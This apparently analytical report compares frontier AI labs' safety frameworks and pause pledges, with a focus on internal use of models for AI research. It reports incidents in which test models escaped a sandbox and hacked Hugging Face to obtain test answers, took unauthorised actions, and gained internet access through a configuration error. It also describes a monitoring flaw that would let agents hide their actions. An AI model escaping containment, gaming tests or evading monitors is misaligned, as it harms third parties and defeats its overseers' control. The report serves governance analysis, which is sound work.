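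Once a model crosses any of these thresholds, Google must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model or begins a "high-risk internal deployment". For the two AI research thresholds, that decision also requires a safety case. Google calls an internal deployment high-risk if the work could enable a severe threat. Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

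Until September 2025, Google reviewed safety cases only before external launches. Google DeepMind (2025) then announced that it would extend the reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced AI research abilities. Version 3.1 of the framework bases the requirement on what staff use the model for. A project to automate AI research needs a safety case whatever its size, but a model that thousands of employees use only to write emails does not. This suits research acceleration better than a rule based on size, because a small team can accelerate research. The framework still lets reviewers treat small deployments as less risky.

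The framework doesn't specify how much research a model must do before its use counts as automation. An engineer who asks a model to write one function is still doing the research, while an agent that designs and runs experiments overnight has automated part of it. Much of the work that Anthropic and OpenAI describe falls between these two examples.

The timing of Google's tests could also weaken the rule. The full assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities is due before the first external deployment, which may be months after staff start using it. Suppose researchers begin running experiments with a new model in February and Google releases it in June. If the model had crossed a threshold by February, it would have needed a safety case then, but the assessment that would show this wouldn't be due until June.

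Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the actual thresholds, to warn that a model may cross one before the next full assessment. It may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research for the same purpose. But the framework doesn't require any of these checks before internal use begins.

A model crosses the acceleration threshold only after its use has sped up progress, so the safety case for that threshold can't come before the use it should govern. At most, the safety case could determine whether that use continues. The automation threshold avoids this problem because it describes what a model can do.

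If Google's reviewers rejected a safety case, staff could not use the model to automate research. Google could still train it further, because approval is required "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development". Weak security could in principle halt training, since Google must adequately protect the model's weights to continue developing it. But Google may accept less security than it recommends if, for example, its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models.

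METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework among those with conditions for halting development. Version 3.1 contains no explicit instruction to halt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

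Google's rule for internal use doesn't cover its misuse thresholds, so if a model becomes dangerously good at hacking or at helping with biological weapons, Google has to review its safeguards before an external release but not before internal use. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach, because its extra duties for internal use depend on a model's hacking ability. Google would have to rely on its stealth threshold to catch a model that could hack its way around monitoring.

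The framework leaves these decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls its single-paragraph governance section thin. If a model past a threshold posed a serious risk that Google had not dealt with, Google "aims" to inform government authorities where this would help, but it does not promise to tell the public.

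### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 7, 2026) replaced a 2025 framework that covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The new version adds loss of control, including a scenario in which AI research speeds up until new capabilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them. Meta therefore now has an AI research threshold.

Meta tests for this in two stages. It first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If so, Meta examines whether the model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company, or whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If a model could contribute substantially to the scenario, Meta then analyzes it further, including with a safety case, to decide whether its risk level is High or Critical.

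According to a footnote, Meta would recognise such an acceleration by a model saturating benchmarks in several fields, such as mathematics and agentic tasks, within six months of their publication. In each field, the model would have to do this with at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period.

Outsiders could check much of this for a released model, which is not true of Google's acceleration threshold. But the result depends on how hard the benchmarks are. Meta could find an acceleration where there was none if designers published several easy benchmarks in a row, and could miss a real acceleration if they published several very hard ones. The test also can't show whether AI caused the progress.

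Meta defines deployment to include internal use, where only its own personnel can use the model. At the High level, Meta may deploy a model only once working safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Read literally, this means the safeguards must be working before staff use the model. But Meta notes that some requirements don't apply to every type of deployment, and it doesn't list which ones apply to internal use. For chemical and biological risks, it promises to have strong evidence that the safeguards work only before deploying a High model "externally".

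Meta's cybersecurity rules are the most specific. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays the planned deployment until it has tested the model on harder challenges. Because the cybersecurity section includes internal deployments, this rule could delay internal use, though a model's research ability would not trigger it.

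In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the Critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. According to the new version's change log, the measure at Critical changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta called the new framework "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*. The Future of Life Institute, however, lists Meta among four companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

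Meta removed its plain promise to stop development, but it still makes development conditional. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, Meta will continue only if it has finished its risk assessments and has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is stricter than OpenAI's halt clause, under which the halt ends once the company has specified its safeguards. Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. A model now meets it if it would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, whereas the old framework required that the model would "uniquely enable" one.

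A table in the same document is more lenient, allowing development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". If a model reached Critical in July and Meta could not validate its safeguards until October, the stricter wording would require Meta to stop training for three months. The table would let it resume in August if it judged that partial safeguards made the risk acceptable.

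Meta uses "development" to mean training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment, so a halt to development would not by itself stop staff from using the model. The separate rule on deployment would stop them if it covers internal use at this level. Tight limits on access might have much the same effect. Meta acknowledges that the security a Critical model needs would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development involves too many people. But it promises these access controls only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

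Meta's framework is clearer than Google's about who makes decisions. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and deployments need the Chief AI Officer's approval. The board oversees compliance, but the director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the framework doesn't give anyone outside that chain of command a veto.

Meta also promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and, "as appropriate", to send the relevant authorities a summary. It would send updates faster if dangerous capabilities increased at an unprecedented rate. Meta's public reports accompany releases and should include evidence from earlier internal use. It would not normally have to publish a report on a model it never released.

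### xAI

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of SpaceX. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, reported that SpaceX's filing ahead of its stock market listing disclosed a wide range of legal risks around Grok.

xAI's current framework (xAI, 2026) took effect on June 30. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has no threshold for AI research. A model that doubled the pace of xAI's research would matter under the framework only if it also raised one of those risks.

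xAI's framework contains an unusually broad condition, under which the company will proceed with the development, marketing "and/or the use" of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. As written, this could stop both training and internal use. But xAI doesn't define an acceptable risk, and it refers to thresholds and risk tiers without stating what they are. In December 2025, METR described xAI's policy at the time as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The June version mentions benchmarks but gives no scores that would require xAI to act, so outsiders can't tell when the company should stop.

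xAI evaluates its models before their "wider deployment" and requires the evaluations before public release. This leaves room for some staff to use a model first. The company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations at other times, including when integrating a model into xAI's own systems materially increases risk. That could cover a model that starts doing much of the company's research, but someone at xAI would have to recognise the increase in risk before the evaluation took place.

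Under its incident response plan, xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, but the plan doesn't require it to.

The new version also puts less emphasis on what a model might do by itself. In the previous version, xAI (2025) gave an example in which better hacking ability raised the risk of "a rogue AI". In the June version, the danger in that passage is that attackers will use the model. Loss of control is still one of the four risks, although xAI calls the exact scenarios speculative.

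xAI names no person or committee that decides whether a risk is acceptable, though it mentions "risk owners" who watch for problems. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions, and no data on AI research in its evaluations. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the current version took effect. The new version does make use conditional on acceptable risk, but without published thresholds, much of the criticism still applies.

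### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic and G42

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, three of these six companies track AI research as a dangerous capability. Amazon and the coding-model startup Magic name it as a separate risk, and Microsoft includes it under "advanced autonomy". The Canadian developer Cohere, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and NVIDIA don't track it. G42's list covers biological threats and hacking, for example, while Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination.

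Microsoft is the only one of the six with both an AI research threshold and conditions for halting development and deployment. It rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. It published a new version of its framework in February 2026, after METR's comparison, and expects to revise the framework significantly over time.

Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that passes its AI research threshold, but METR lists Amazon as having conditions for halting only deployment. Whether Amazon would have to stop internal use depends on whether it counts that use as deployment. Magic has conditions for halting development but not deployment, so it could have to stop training a model while its engineers kept using the latest checkpoint. When Magic published its policy, it had not yet written its detailed tests, but it promised to develop them before deploying frontier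 coding models.

G42 has conditions for halting deployment and development, and NVIDIA has them for development only, but neither company ties them to AI research. METR found no halting conditions in Cohere's framework. All six companies promise to protect their model weights from theft, but this doesn't restrict use by staff.

### Chinese developers and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Z.ai confirmed in its survey response that it had not published one. The company had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, and its response came more than a year after their February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework.

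The three companies may have safeguards they have not published. The institute credits Z.ai with some protections against threats from internal deployment, and it notes that all three companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. But none of them has a framework, so none has made a public commitment about when it would stop using a model for AI research.

The French developer Mistral hasn't published a full framework either. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the institute's index penalises open-source developers. Mistral publishes its model weights, so customers can add their own safety controls and independent researchers can examine the models. This is a reasonable defence of how Mistral releases models, but it doesn't apply to internal use, because staff can use a model that nobody outside has examined until the weights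 are published. The same is true of Chinese developers that publish their weights.

### What companies report about testing before broad internal use

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies in its index a survey with three questions about internal deployment. The survey defined broad internal deployment as many teams having access to a model for normal work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, although xAI had answered in 2025.

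The first question was whether outside evaluators had tested the company's latest model before or after broad internal deployment. OpenAI answered that they had finished afterwards, the same answer it gave in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's framework, in which the company promises to run its own automated tests before deployment. But many teams were using the model before outsiders had finished testing it. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

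OpenAI chose none of the survey's standard answers on what testing it requires before broad internal deployment. It explained that internal use becomes a concern in itself once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, because a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research could then plausibly succeed. OpenAI was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards, and it described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. In 2025 it had answered the same question by pointing to its rules for Critical models, so it had since come to see internal use as risky at a lower level of capability. OpenAI did not name a test in either answer that a model must pass before most staff can use it.

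The published results contain only one other answer to each question. One company among Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai reported that outside tests were complete before broad internal deployment. The answer about required testing described formal requirements that are less strict than those for release and cover AI research, hacking, a model's awareness of its situation, and scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The answer about safeguards listed filters against misuse, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all internal interactions, and live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs.

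The five companies that responded in 2025 gave more varied answers. One had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and another required the same effort for it as for release. A third, OpenAI, referred to its framework.

These answers are weak evidence about AI research in particular. The institute can't verify them, and one question mentions AI research in the option for less strict internal requirements but not in the option for equally strict ones. A company that picked the "equally strict" option would therefore not have revealed whether it tests for research acceleration.

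### What the frameworks leave to the companies' discretion

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score only 54%.

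Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The condition xAI adopted for its June 2026 framework has the same weakness.

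Several companies judged their risk by comparison with their competitors. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others can then lower theirs without appearing to add much risk. Google's newer framework still allows such comparisons for security.

Few companies gave anyone the job of challenging such decisions. Only Anthropic described in detail a position like an executive risk officer, though Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

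Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is so uncertain. Discretion is a bigger problem for internal use than for release, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when its staff start using it.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. They also predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the study, also supplied criteria and evidence for the Future of Life Institute's assessment of frameworks. The low marks in the two assessments are therefore not fully independent, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

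### The frameworks compared

The table's rows for Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 and the South Korean company Naver rely on the December 2025 findings of METR and of Stelling and colleagues. METR did not separately record duties that apply before internal use. The other rows reflect the latest frameworks published as of early December 2026.

| Developer | Does it have an AI research threshold? | Does any duty apply before internal use? | Does any clause stop training or internal use? | Who decides? |
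|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No fixed safety standard; some riskier internal models require a published analysis, which can come after use begins | Delays "as needed", in two situations that depend on competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
| OpenAI | Yes, at High and Critical | Automated tests for covered models; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use at High in cybersecurity | Halt to "further development" at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions |
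| Google DeepMind | Yes, two | Approved safety case before high-risk internal use of a model past either threshold | High-risk internal use can't start without approval; no explicit halt to training | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | Yes, under loss of control | Probably, since "deployment" includes internal use, but some duties may not apply | At Critical, development continues only with safeguards or acceptable risk, depending on the passage | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk |
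| xAI | No | Risks must be acceptable, but evaluations may come after limited use | Yes, if risks are unacceptable, which xAI doesn't define | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Yes, under advanced autonomy | Not recorded separately | Conditions for halting deployment and development | Role similar to a risk officer, without details |
| Amazon | Yes | Not recorded separately | Conditions for halting deployment only | No executive risk officer found |
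| NVIDIA | No | Not recorded separately | Conditions for halting development only | No executive risk officer found |
| Cohere | No | Not recorded separately | None found | Role similar to a risk officer, without details |
| Magic | Yes | Not recorded separately | Conditions for halting development only | No executive risk officer found |
| G42 | No | Not recorded separately | Conditions for halting deployment and development | Role similar to a risk officer, without details |
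| Naver | No | Not recorded separately | Conditions for halting deployment only | No executive risk officer found |
| Z.ai | No published framework | None published | None published | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | None published | None published | Not published |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | None published | None published | Not published |
| Mistral | No full framework published | None published | None published | Not published |

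## What the 2026 slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Before 2026, OpenAI had never designated a model as Critical, so its promise to halt development had never applied. The promise was first tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, but in November it announced that it had delayed a training run anyway.

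### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. The models included the newly public GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. They escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

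OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps were the closest either company came to ending internal use of a particular model. OpenAI presented them as a response to the incident, not as a result of the model crossing a threshold.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported on July 25 that several outside experts believed the models had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

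Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he noted that the flaws they exploited may not have covered "all severity levels". That doubt affects only the first definition. The second fits the July events better, because the models had a narrow goal and found a way to reach it on their own. OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

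OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models involved in the breach were Critical. It later said that Astra, which was not involved, was the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that the models in the breach had not been given that designation.

The experts also questioned whether OpenAI had followed its clearest rule on internal use, which requires safeguards against misalignment before the company deploys a model with High cybersecurity capability internally at large scale. In February, critics had first accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. Tyler Johnson argued that the models in the July breach, which reportedly operated on their own for days, clearly could.

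That answers OpenAI's defence from February, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the rule in July. The breach happened during a test, which isn't necessarily a large-scale deployment, and OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how widely staff were using the same models for everyday work, and with what safeguards.

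### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI first responded to the breach by pausing all internal work on its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. Research agents need to run code for most of their work, so this pause probably slowed AI research more than delaying a release would have.

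OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution when it concluded, on the night of August 6, that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Activities that met them could continue with monitoring.

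On August 18, many Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. It restarted the large reinforcement learning run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to make the model widely available but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

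### Whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised

OpenAI presented the August slowdown as an application of its framework. It planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company announced the slowdown within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

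But the framework's promise to "halt further development" suggests more than a slowdown. Some training of Astra continued throughout August because it already met the new security requirements. OpenAI applied the promise to each activity separately and stopped only those that didn't meet the requirements.

OpenAI could reply that the halt did not yet apply because it had not designated Astra as Critical. Acting on a suspicion was more cautious than waiting for proof, but it also meant that by the time OpenAI made the designation, it had added new safeguards and restarted its largest run, so no formal halt had to begin. A company that can choose when to make a designation can do the work first and declare the threshold crossed afterwards.

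OpenAI went further than the narrowest reading of its promise, under which "further development" would cover only the version of Astra it had just tested. The large training run it held back was for future versions. But OpenAI did not stop all use of Astra to help build them.

The cause of the slowdown is also unclear. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the breach, and in its August 18 post gave both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also added political pressure by signing an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. OpenAI might have done much the same without a halt clause.

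Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### A second stop in September

Events in September supported Adler's concern about controls. About a month or less after OpenAI restarted its large training run under stricter security rules, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

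OpenAI then barred internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1. It announced the resumption three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI's September pause seems to have covered internal use as well, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. That would make it a broader stop to internal use than the August slowdown, when Astra work could continue if it met the security rules. But OpenAI paused because of an incident, not because a model had reached a new capability threshold.

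OpenAI's decision to resume depended partly on monitoring, which had weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October. OpenAI itself chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

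### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's first slowdown in 2026 also followed incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, including one run by the UK AI Security Institute. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended some reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

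The suspension covered only higher-risk environments, the practice settings where a model was most likely to learn or do something dangerous. By September 1, most of this training had resumed. Some environments stayed closed until Anthropic could review them by hand or update its monitoring. The company didn't announce a pause in staff use of its models.

The larger slowdown became public on November 30. Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic might extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

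According to the essay, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests. It had also postponed "full internal deployment of a frontier model", limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages but treats the three measures as applying to a single model. That can't be right, because staff can't use a model whose pre-training hasn't started. The internally restricted model must be a different one that Anthropic had already trained.

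This restriction is the part of Anthropic's slowdown most relevant to internal use, but the company has revealed little about it. Amodei did not name the model or say how long the restriction lasted, how many employees kept access, or what they could do with the model. Anthropic postponed *full* deployment, which suggests that some staff were still using the model. The restriction might have had little effect on the pace of research if those staff were AI researchers, but the effect could have been large if they were all safety testers.

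Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing models remained available to customers.

### Whether Anthropic's policy required the delay

Anthropic's scaling policy almost certainly didn't require the delay. The policy commits Anthropic to delay only if its competitors are all far behind or all demonstrably safe. In his essay, Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and they disclose too little to show that they are all safe. He also calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral".

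The policy also sets no fixed safety standard for internal use, so Anthropic could have given all its staff the restricted model without breaking an explicit rule.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, points out that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. The two could be related, since the policy's plans at that threshold include security and monitoring work, but the policy doesn't make training wait for that work. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard the company had recently set for itself, without tying it to the threshold.

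The delay resembles the pauses in version 2.2 of the policy, which required training to wait for adequate security. But this time Anthropic set the standard privately, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether the company met the standard or lowered it.

A voluntary delay can still be a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that slowing down must hurt a company's share price.

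### How far the slowdowns reached AI research

The table covers both companies from July to the end of November. It leaves out Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No separate stop announced | Stopped for the next generation until at least January |
| Reinforcement learning | Stopped for two weeks on the latest models, until August 28 for the largest run, and again in September; smaller runs continued in August | Stopped for several weeks in higher-risk environments; most has resumed |
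| Internal use for research | Stopped for one prototype; restricted for other frontier models; apparently stopped for the most advanced models in September | Restricted for one unnamed model, to an unknown extent; no limit announced for others |
| Safety work | Continued, with priority in the secure environments | Expanded |
| Release | Delayed for Astra, which is now public | Stopped for general release of new frontier models; existing models remain available |

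Pre-training is the clearest example of what Anthropic stopped, but most of its research could continue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay does not apply to all of the company's research and development. Researchers can therefore use the six-week delay to find better ways to train the model, then apply them when the run starts.

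An example in Anthropic's scaling policy gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In it, a company at double the normal pace improves its efficiency 27-fold in a year. At that rate, a six-week delay from November to January would let a run get about 1.46 times as much out of the same chips (27^(6/52)). At the normal rate of threefold a year, the factor would be only 1.14. Moving more than 100 people to safety work should reduce the gain, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

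The delay could also free up chips. If Anthropic used them to give its researchers 50% more computing power for experiments, discovery would speed up by about 22% under the square-root rule in Cotra's model. Anthropic might instead use the chips for safety research or to serve customers. A training delay slows AI research only if the company also limits what its researchers do with the time and computing power the delay frees.

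One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and been about to move on to post-training anyway, in which case the "pause" would be a normal part of its schedule. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. The transfer of senior staff also makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely, though part of the delay could still have been convenient.

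OpenAI's restrictions stopped agents from running code and using tools, so they affected its researchers more directly. It is unclear how much research the company lost, because staff could have switched to older models, done more work by hand, or used Astra in environments that met the new rules. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

### Why a cyberattack threshold is easier to act on

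The Astra case is evidence that OpenAI will delay training and release when it suspects a model has become dangerous, but much weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI could build safeguards against cyberattacks by its model in weeks. It could isolate the model from the internet, monitor it and stop suspicious activity. Once these safeguards worked, the company could argue that it was safe to continue. But the safeguards wouldn't slow down a model that did AI research well. To limit research acceleration, OpenAI would have to restrict useful work that its own staff had approved.

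It would also be harder to know when to stop. OpenAI could test Astra's hacking ability directly and reached its August conclusion after only a few days of evaluations, whereas the company's lagging indicator for self-improvement takes months to meet. OpenAI could act earlier on a forecast or the leading indicator, but those would be easier to dispute than a successful attack in a test.

A breach also has victims who can report it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems and made it public before OpenAI disclosed its part, which made the problem difficult to ignore. But if a model helped OpenAI build its successor in half the usual time, no outside company would find evidence of that in its security logs.

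Anthropic's slowdown is a closer test than OpenAI's of whether pause pledges cover internal use, because Anthropic had declared that its AI research threshold was met. It increased security, added safety staff and delayed a training run, but did not announce a general stop to using its existing models for AI research.

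## Whether unreleased models are the main gap in pause pledges

Anthropic's researchers could keep using its existing models throughout the November slowdown. Some critics think this kind of freedom is the biggest flaw in pause pledges. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research inside a company before the public gets the model.
2. The company's duties begin when it releases the model.
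3. Outsiders can't see what the company's unreleased models are doing.
4. The company can therefore keep its pledge while AI research speeds up dangerously anyway.

Stix and colleagues made the fullest version of this case in a 2025 report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They warned that AI progress could accelerate out of control inside a company with no sign visible to outsiders. Chan, Winter and colleagues raised the same concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder co-wrote the paper, so some people inside AI companies share the concern.

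A day after the paper came out, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who co-wrote it, told reporters about problems they already saw. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that companies often run their strongest models internally with key safeguards off. The following week, Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

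### Where the acceleration starts

Some observers don't consider AI's role in AI research unusual. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how they compare it to programmers moving from machine code to modern programming languages. Better tools have helped people build better tools for decades without progress accelerating out of control.

Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it can take over a growing share of the research. A better programming language only speeds up programming. If AI also designs and analyses the experiments, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the work on the next one.

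To estimate what would happen once AI did all the research, the paper uses a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for this, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

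Limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion in AI progress if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow. Training runs that last three months or more could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues think the gains so far are too small to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

The critics are therefore right about where the acceleration starts, although nobody knows how far it will go. METR's assessment supports their claim for Anthropic, and OpenAI's own figures support it for OpenAI. Google has reported using AI to some degree in almost all its coding, technical design and development of research ideas, but that doesn't show how much faster its research has become.

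The focus on *unreleased* models is harder to defend, because companies also use their released models for research. Brinton would restrict companies to public models for this work, but doesn't think the rule would slow AI down enough by itself. According to Anthropic's figures, its internal models were on average about two months of progress ahead of its public ones, so under this rule its researchers would have had slightly older tools that would still have sped up their work.

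The rule would also need to specify which version of a released model staff could use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies, counts a public model as an internal risk too if staff have a version with fewer safety filters or more access.

### Whether duties begin at release

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta now all cover internal use in some way, so the claim that duties begin only at release is less accurate than it was in early 2025.

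These duties still rarely limit how much AI research a model can do. Google's safety case comes closest to doing so. OpenAI's clearest duty depends on a model's hacking ability, and Anthropic's is mostly a duty to publish.

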